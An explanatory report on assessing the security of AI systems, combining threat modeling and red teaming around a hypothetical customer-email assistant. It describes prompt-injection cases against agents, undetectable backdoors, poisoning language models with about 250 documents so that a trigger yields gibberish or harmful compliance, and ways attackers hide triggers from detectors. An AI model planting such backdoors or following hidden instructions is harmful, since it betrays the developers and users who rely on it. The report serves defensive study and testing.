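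Some attacks cause harm without breaking control-flow integrity. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's website. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's code and asking another model for its opinion, but they also designed attacks to get around both checks. Such checks depend on how models interpret images and text, so testers still have to measure how often the checks fail.

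Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, to address faulty label tracking. Their computer-checked proof shows that, in any LLMbda program, data marked secret can affect public output only through whether the program finishes. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures were on the same task, in which a user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The plan had explicitly declared the file trustworthy, and a proof about data flow can't establish whether a bill is genuine.

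### Can a tester find a hidden backdoor?

Proofs can also show that testing will fail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns an accurate model but can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it, and sells this service to applicants.

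The backdoor uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The firm adds a check that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model returns whatever answer the firm wants. Otherwise it returns the same answer as the original model. To find even one application on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature.

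The proof assumes that the bank can only submit applications and look at the answers, that it has a realistic amount of computing power, and that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved the last assumption, but most modern cryptography depends on it. If all three hold, a bank that tested millions of applications would have practically no chance of finding the backdoor. The statistics of null results do not help, because the firm's customers submit inputs that no tester could construct.

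The bank might do better by inspecting the model, since this construction does not hide the signature check. But for two simple types of neural network, Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with all the model's internal values and training data. The firm follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The proofs that these backdoors are undetectable rely on more specialized assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems.

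These stronger results don't extend to today's language models, whose developers start from random values and then adjust them over very many training steps. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. They also thought it unlikely that an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor just by poisoning data, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces.

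### How 250 documents can poison a model

An outsider who can only contribute training data can still do damage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities tested how much data an attacker would need. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

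Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The documents were meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

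The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, using a trigger that made the model comply. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Developers therefore can't dismiss poisoning just because an attacker could supply only a tiny share of their data.

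The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial model. Gibberish is easy to teach, and more useful backdoors might need more examples. The largest models tested were small by current standards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training.

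### What can records of origin establish?

Outsiders may have an easy way to poison the email assistant if its developers train it on customers' emails. Anyone can add to the training data by writing in, and a persistent attacker could send 250 emails. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably see nothing wrong. But if the company records who sent each email and when, the developers can limit how many emails from one sender go into the training data. After an incident, they can remove a suspect's emails and retrain the model. An attacker could get around the limit by using many addresses, so the record is more useful if the company has verified the senders.

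Records can sometimes rule out a route of attack. If the training data contains only text written by employees, and the logs show that nobody else could change it, customers can't have poisoned it. No test of the finished model could establish that. A company that trains on public web pages can't rule out poisoning this way. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text before a developer copied it.

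A company that rents or downloads its model depends on the supplier's records. It can compare a digital fingerprint of the downloaded file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) with the one the supplier published. A match is good evidence that nobody changed the file on the way. But if an intruder tampered with the model before the supplier calculated the fingerprint, the fingerprints would still match, because the supplier would have published the one for the tampered version.

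A dishonest supplier can also write false records. Cryptographic methods could let a supplier prove that it ran a particular training program on particular data, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that such a proof would not rule out a backdoor if the supplier chose the random numbers used in training. The customer would have to provide those numbers, or several parties would have to generate them together. This might work for a customer who only rents computing power, but it is much harder for one who also relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model, as nearly everyone who rents a language model does.

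### Progress in detecting backdoors

Detection methods improved in 2026, at least for backdoors whose makers had not tried to evade detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that gets a model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorized, then looks for phrases that recur in them. Its users don't need to know the trigger or its effect in advance. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models with a more varied backdoor, which made them write insecure code.

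*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find triggers without running the model. In two small language models, a calculation on the weights ranked part of the trigger phrase first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then acted as an attacker who knew the method and left the scanned parts of the model unchanged during training, except for filling some of them with noise. Recovery fell to 0 of 16, and the noise did not weaken the backdoor. However, in the eight models where the attacker had deliberately suppressed the signal, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, so a better way of combining the results might recover it.

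Other detectors look for unusual activity inside a model while it runs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that these worked well on a simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly, but several worked less well on a trigger that depended on context. They may also miss backdoors from the first stage of training, because those backdoors might not produce abnormal activity. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models whose makers had planted harmless triggers at that stage, and found signs that the backdoors used the model's normal machinery.

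These results are compatible with the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, which concerns a trainer who designs a backdoor to be undetectable. A scan is worthwhile when an outsider may have poisoned some of the data, but a clean scan is little evidence that a skilled and malicious supplier hasn't planted a backdoor.

The company can still limit what a compromised model could do. Garby and colleagues proved that in LLMbda even a plan written by a fully compromised model is still subject to the checks built into the agent's tools, as long as the plan cannot mark untrusted data as trusted. The developers have to label the data correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. If they did this for the email assistant, its mail tool would block any attempt to send one customer's record to another customer, whether or not the supplier had planted a backdoor.

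## How should the two be combined in one assessment?

Before a mail tool can block one customer's record from reaching another, the owner has to decide that such a leak must never happen, and a developer has to write the check. A tester then has to try to get around it. Each needs something from the person before, so a combined assessment works best in roughly this order:

1. The developers and the owner draw up the threat model and fix whatever they already know how to fix.
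2. They turn the open questions into instructions for the testers.
3. The testers attack the system, starting with those questions and then following their own ideas.
4. The developers correct the threat model and repair the system, and the testers repeat the attacks that worked.
5. They all agree on which later changes would put the answers out of date.

The early repairs save money, because a company gains little by paying testers to find problems that its developers already know about.

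### What should developers give the testers?

Microsoft's AI red team, which has tested more than 100 products, describes an attack by five elements: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques used, the weakness that lets the attack work, and its impact. Developers can describe the system and who has access to it. The owner can name the impacts that matter, which depend on the product. The same model can do far more damage summarizing patients' records than helping someone write a story. The testers have to find the techniques and the weaknesses.

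For the email assistant, the instructions might fit on one page:

- **Target:** a full copy of the product, with its mailbox, database and mail tool, and invented customers in place of real ones
- **Attacker:** a stranger with a few email accounts and no password, who sees only the replies and can send 200 messages a day
- **Success:** an invented customer's details reach anybody else, or the assistant promises a refund
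- **Limits:** no attacks on the live service and no phone calls to the support desk

The description of the attacker matters because a tester with an administrator's password could easily extract records without learning what a stranger can do. The definition of success prevents later argument about whether an odd reply counts as a leak.

Security testers call the limits "rules of engagement." *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams should adopt them from conventional security testing, along with threat modeling before the attack. It cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported a planning stage. The testers may still have planned, since researchers often leave routine preparation out of a paper. But readers may not be able to tell which attacker the testers were imitating.

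Sinha and colleagues also want red teams to estimate, before they start, how valuable each part of the system is and how likely someone is to exploit it. In the 2020 proposal, by contrast, red teaming itself helps to assess that likelihood. A team can do both by using a rough early estimate to decide where to spend its time, then revising the likelihood after the attacks.

It is less obvious whether testers should see the whole threat model. Reading it could save them days of work, but developers' lists of threats are often incomplete, and testers who have read one might overlook many of the same threats the developers did. A company with two groups of testers could show the threat model to one and give the other only the page of instructions. With a single group, it could hand over the threat model halfway through the testing.

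Testers also need permission to look beyond the AI model. In one operation, Microsoft's testers found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in an application that used AI to process video. A flaw in that version let an attacker make the server send requests of the attacker's choosing. An up-to-date software inventory could have revealed the old version without an attack.

Cases like this support Sinha and colleagues' main argument, that one red team should cover both the AI and the ordinary software around it. Their opponents reply that AI flaws are different in kind and need separate specialists and reporting channels. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers look for the easiest way in, whichever kind of flaw it uses. Against the email assistant, an attacker could combine a forged sender address with a hidden instruction, and two teams that each tested one half might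 miss the combination. Their position paper doesn't measure whether joint teams find more flaws, but the argument is convincing for a product in which a model controls ordinary tools.

### A small example: Husky AI

Security researcher Johann Rehberger built Husky AI, a small web application that decides whether a picture shows a husky. In 2020, he documented on his blog, Embrace The Red, how he went from threat modeling the application to attacking it. *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes how he chose what to attack.

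Rehberger drew the system in Microsoft's threat-modeling tool, which automatically proposed 96 threats. Many were repetitive, and he writes that engineers often complain about the tool's noise, but he valued it for raising threats that people forget. He then wrote up the 19 most significant threats, with the existing protection against each, and noted a "red team opportunity" wherever he wanted a test. His final list had nine attacks. Three were ways to find pictures the model would get wrong, and the others included stealing the model, altering it and planting a backdoor in a software library.

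| Threat | Rehberger's answer as the builder | Test he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder obtains pictures that users uploaded | The application holds them only briefly in memory | Break in and look for copies in temporary folders |
| An attacker steals the engineers' login keys | Passphrases protect the keys | Steal the keys and check that the passphrases are strong |
| An attacker submits pictures until the model makes a mistake | No protection yet, though a limit on requests would help | Submit large numbers of pictures |
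| Someone alters the model and denies it | No protection | Alter the model and see whether anyone can prove who did it |
| Users poison the model with mislabeled uploads | Not applicable, because the model does not learn from uploads | None |

Rehberger marked five of the 19 threats as mitigated or "considered mitigated," and proposed tests for four of those five. If a developer lists only unsolved problems for the red team, it won't check whether the supposed mitigations work. Rehberger also had good reasons not to carry out some attacks. For an attacker who deletes the training pictures, he suggested a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an incident without touching the system. He considered another for tampering with the test pictures, because doing it for real seemed risky.

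A change to the system can make an earlier answer wrong. Rehberger's threat model lists mislabeled uploads as "not applicable". If Rehberger had later started to train the model on users' pictures, that entry would have been wrong until someone updated it.

Rehberger had trouble fitting the altered pictures of an evasion attack into STRIDE, and he calls them spoofing in one place and tampering in another. This made no practical difference because he tested them anyway. But a team that relied on the six categories alone might never have thought of them, as Shostack warned. Rehberger also left membership inference for later. He built, analyzed and attacked the system himself, so the case illustrates the procedure well but is weak evidence of how many threats it finds.

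### How much do security techniques overlap?

If two techniques found mostly the same weaknesses, a company could save money by using only one. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) tested four techniques for such overlap on OpenMRS, an open-source medical-records system with almost four million lines of code.

| Technique | Weaknesses found | Found by no other technique | More severe weaknesses |
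|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanning, in which programs search the source code | 823 | 822 | 142 |
| Exploratory testing, in which people improvise attacks | 185 | 157 | 165 |
| Systematic testing, in which people follow test cases written in advance | 37 | 11 | 32 |
| Dynamic scanning, in which programs attack the running system | 23 | 13 | 17 |

Together, the four techniques found 1,033 different weaknesses. Only one, a setting that let error messages reveal sensitive information about the system, was found by all four. Dropping any one technique would have meant missing at least 11 weaknesses.

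Exploratory testing found the largest number of severe weaknesses, but only because the researchers moved 233 similar flaws in the handling of web requests to the less severe group. The scanners had rated all of these flaws as high severity or worse. One of the researchers' reasons for the change was that a dynamic scanner had rated a similar flaw as low. Without the change, static scanning would have led by 375 to 165.

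The totals also reflect unequal effort, since 62 students did the exploratory testing while a small team of researchers ran the scanners. In a separate comparison, student teams used all four techniques on parts of the system and reported their hours. They found an average of 2.22 weaknesses per hour by exploratory testing and 1.17 by static scanning. But the researchers estimated their own rate with the static scanners at 18 or more per hour, so the students' ranking may not hold for experienced staff.

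Systematic testing found few weaknesses, but they covered a wider range. Its 131 test cases came from a published security standard. It found at least one weakness in every category the study could cover on a well-known list of the ten main risks to web applications. Exploratory testing was strongest on injection flaws, in which an attacker gets a program to treat input as commands, and found 119 of the 150 severe ones. The email assistant's testers could likewise spend part of their time working through the threat model, for breadth, and the rest pursuing whatever looks promising.

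After the testing, the OpenMRS developers also told the researchers that error messages revealing source code details mattered little because the code is public, so the researchers lowered the severity of those findings. The same messages might be a serious problem in a product whose code is secret. Testers can find a weakness without knowing the facts about the business that affect how serious it is.

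Elder and colleagues chose four techniques that people use during or after programming, which left out threat modeling. They studied one system, with no machine-learning model under test. Their results are good evidence that security techniques can overlap very little, but they don't show how many extra weaknesses a company would find by adding threat modeling to red teaming.

### An assessment of the email assistant

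The table below gives ten questions for the assistant. A real assessment would have more, but each of these leads to a different decision.

| Question | Who answers | Evidence required | What the answer establishes | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who can put text into the model's prompt? | Developers | The code that assembles the prompt, with the possible writers of each part | The routes open to an attacker's text | A new data source or a new field in the customer record |
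| 2. What can the assistant's database account read? | Developers | The account's permissions | The most that a leak through the database could expose | A change in permissions or a new table |
| 3. Can the assistant send mail without approval? | Developers | The mail server's settings and a list of every other way out | Whether one hijacked reply can reach an outsider | A new tool or a changed setting |
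| 4. How bad would a leak be? | Owner | Contracts, legal advice and an estimate of the cost | How much protection and testing to pay for | New kinds of customer data |
| 5. Could customers' emails have entered the training data? | Developers and the model's supplier | Training records and the supplier's contract | Whether customers had this route to poison the model, and whether it could have memorized their letters | Any further training |
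| 6. Will the assistant obey instructions hidden in an email? | Testers | Records of adaptive attacks on the full copy and on a weakened copy | A proven weakness, or a limited reason for confidence | A new model, prompt, filter or attack method |
| 7. Can a sender obtain another customer's details? | Developers, then testers | The code that restricts lookups, and attempts to get an invented customer's details | Whether the restriction covers every route that the testers tried | A change to lookups, stored data or tools |
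| 8. Can a stranger pass as a customer? | Developers, then testers | The design of the identity check, and attempts to deceive it | Whether a "verified" sender is really the customer | A new mail provider or login method |
| 9. Would anyone notice an attack? | Testers and security staff | Alerts raised by test attacks that the staff did not expect | Whether monitoring catches attacks of that kind | New alert rules or a change of staff |
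| 10. How often do strangers try? | Security staff | A random sample of incoming mail | A recent rate of attempts | A newly published attack, or the passage of a few months |

Suppose the developers and the testers disagree about question 7. The developers answer that senders can obtain only their own details, and show the reviewer the code that limits each lookup to the verified sender. A tester then writes from one invented customer's account and receives another's home address. Both sides have good evidence, so the reviewer has to find out how the tester got the address despite the limit in the code.

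The reviewer should first check that the developers and testers examined the same version. If the developers added the restriction last week and the testers attacked an older copy, the testers should repeat the attack on the new one. The reviewer should also confirm that the leak is real. This is easy here because the assistant could hardly have guessed the address, which belongs to an invented customer and appears nowhere else.

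Next, the developers compare the reply with the database log. The log contains one lookup, which returned only the sender's own record, so the restriction worked. The address came from the saved summaries of earlier conversations. The software finds a summary by the case number in an email's subject line and doesn't check who sent the email. The tester had typed the other customer's case number.

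The developers were therefore right about database lookups, but question 7 covered customers' details wherever the company keeps them, so the test result changes the answer to yes. The developers add the store of summaries to the diagram and write a check that a summary belongs to the sender. The testers then repeat the original attack, try variations on it, and send ordinary emails to make sure that real customers can still continue a conversation. The developers should also look for other places that rely on a case number, such as a folder of attachments.

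Suppose instead that the testers find no leak, but the developers know that the software retrieves summaries without checking the sender. The testers' copy might have contained no summaries, or the testers might not have thought to type a case number. The code is then the stronger evidence, because it shows a route that the failed attacks did not cover. The company should fix the flaw without waiting for someone to exploit it.

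When a test contradicts a broad answer from the developers, the reviewer should accept the reproduced attack and find out which part of the answer is still true. The reviewer should also keep in the assessment every weakness that the developers can demonstrate from the code or settings, even if a test finds nothing.

### What should happen to the findings?

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that organizations track each problem that testers report, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix hasn't introduced a new one.

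The paper also recommends that system-level assessment and model testing inform each other. What an organization learns about the whole system, such as who uses it and what it connects to, should determine which tests it runs on the model. An organization that finds a weakness in the model should reconsider the risks of the whole system. For example, if testers discover that the email assistant's model readily follows instructions written in a foreign language, the developers need to check which other products use that model.

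*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* goes further and proposes that red teams question a project from its inception, including whether it needs AI at all. At that stage, red teaming is hard to distinguish from threat modeling. The paper does not test its framework, which covers seven stages from inception to retirement. A small company could not staff a red team at every stage, but it could invite one tester to the first planning meeting at very little cost.

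Fixing a weakness in a model is often harder than fixing ordinary code. Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, and recommend treating each as a class that contains many specific attacks. If a tester fools the assistant with an emailed fake notice from the company's IT department, the developers can block that notice within an hour, but the model remains vulnerable to the wider class of attacks in which it obeys text in an email. The record of findings should list the specific attack and the class separately, so that nobody assumes blocking one message fixed the underlying weakness.

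For an open class, developers can put a control outside the model, such as a restriction on lookups, or make attacks harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues compare this with Spectre, a family of processor flaws that engineers have generally contained with safeguards because they could not remove the cause. Microsoft's AI red team similarly recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, without expecting any round to make a system perfectly secure.

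### Which changes reopen the assessment?

Repeating the whole assessment after every update would be too expensive, but the last column of the assistant's table helps narrow down what to repeat. If the supplier replaces the language model, the developers' answers about permissions still hold because the database account is the same. The attacks behind question 6 need repeating, as do any attempts at questions 7 and 8 that relied on deceiving the model. If the company gives the assistant access to a shared calendar, questions 1 and 3 come first, because a calendar entry can bring in a stranger's text and carry data out.

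Testers should keep every attack that has worked and rerun them all after each change, as programmers rerun tests for old bugs. An attack that works again shows that the change has brought back a weakness. The company learns much less if all the old attacks fail, because an adaptive attacker would try new ones.

Some answers become outdated even if the company changes nothing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends monitoring a system's behavior over time because its surroundings and users change. Attackers also get better tools, so a good result on question 6 should include the date and the name of the attacking model.

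Somebody has to be responsible for each answer, or changes will go unnoticed. A supplier may update a rented model without the company's developers doing anything, so the company should use a fixed version if the supplier offers one. Otherwise, the company can run a small set of attacks every night and investigate if the results change.

### What do current rules require?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for finished AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them, such as the language model that the email assistant's builders rent. It applies to companies that place either on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The table compares the Act's main security requirements with those of three other documents.

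| Rule | Who it covers | Documentation | Adversarial testing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring | Risk management and technical documentation | Systems must resist attacks, but the Act names no particular test | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Evaluation results and a description of adversarial testing | Compulsory | Applies now |
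| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Model developers who sign it | Reports on each model's risks and safeguards | Evaluations, usually including some by independent outsiders | Voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223, a European security standard for AI | Developers and operators of AI systems | A threat analysis that they keep up to date | Security testing before release, preferably by independent testers | Voluntary |
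| NIST's catalog of security controls | US federal systems | A risk assessment, updated after significant changes | Penetration testing for high-impact systems, with red-team exercises as an optional addition | In use |

In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Providers must show in their technical documentation that their systems comply, though smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 15 requires resistance to attacks such as data poisoning and evasion. The law doesn't specify how to show this resistance, but a provider would struggle to support a claim about it without attacking the trained model.

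A provider can also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, if the system falls under that law and meets certain conditions. Under the July amendment, a system already on the market before the new dates is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and then the provider has to comply in full.

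If a business turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the amendment also requires the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may convert its system to a high-risk use. A buyer who plans such a use should look for that statement before signing a contract.

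Companies still lack an agreed way to demonstrate compliance. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard for securing high-risk systems against poisoned data, poisoned components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards that would create a legal presumption of compliance had appeared by then, and it covered quality management.

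The Act is more explicit about general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires their developers to conduct and document adversarial testing. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can follow the code of practice to show how they comply, but according to the European Parliament's timeline, this does not create a presumption of conformity.

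A reader of this documentation should check what the developer means by "robustness." *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning research on robustness covers unwanted changes in a model's output from both adversarial and non-adversarial causes. A robustness report might therefore cover blurred photographs and spelling mistakes but no attacks.

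ETSI's standard comes closest to the combined procedure for the email assistant. Under it, developers and operators should include AI-specific attacks when they model threats, revisit the analysis when a configuration changes, and treat a major update as a new version and test it again. None of the standard sets of controls in NIST's catalog includes red-team exercises, although an agency can add them, so the catalog requires less attack testing than the 2020 Microsoft paper implied.

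The email assistant would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act, since answering customers' questions is not one of the listed uses. The underlying model's supplier may have to test it with simulated attacks, but those tests concern large-scale harm and may not reveal whether one company's assistant leaks addresses. EU data-protection law still applies to the customer records. It requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular tests of the safeguards where appropriate, but does not specify that those tests must include attacks on the assistant.
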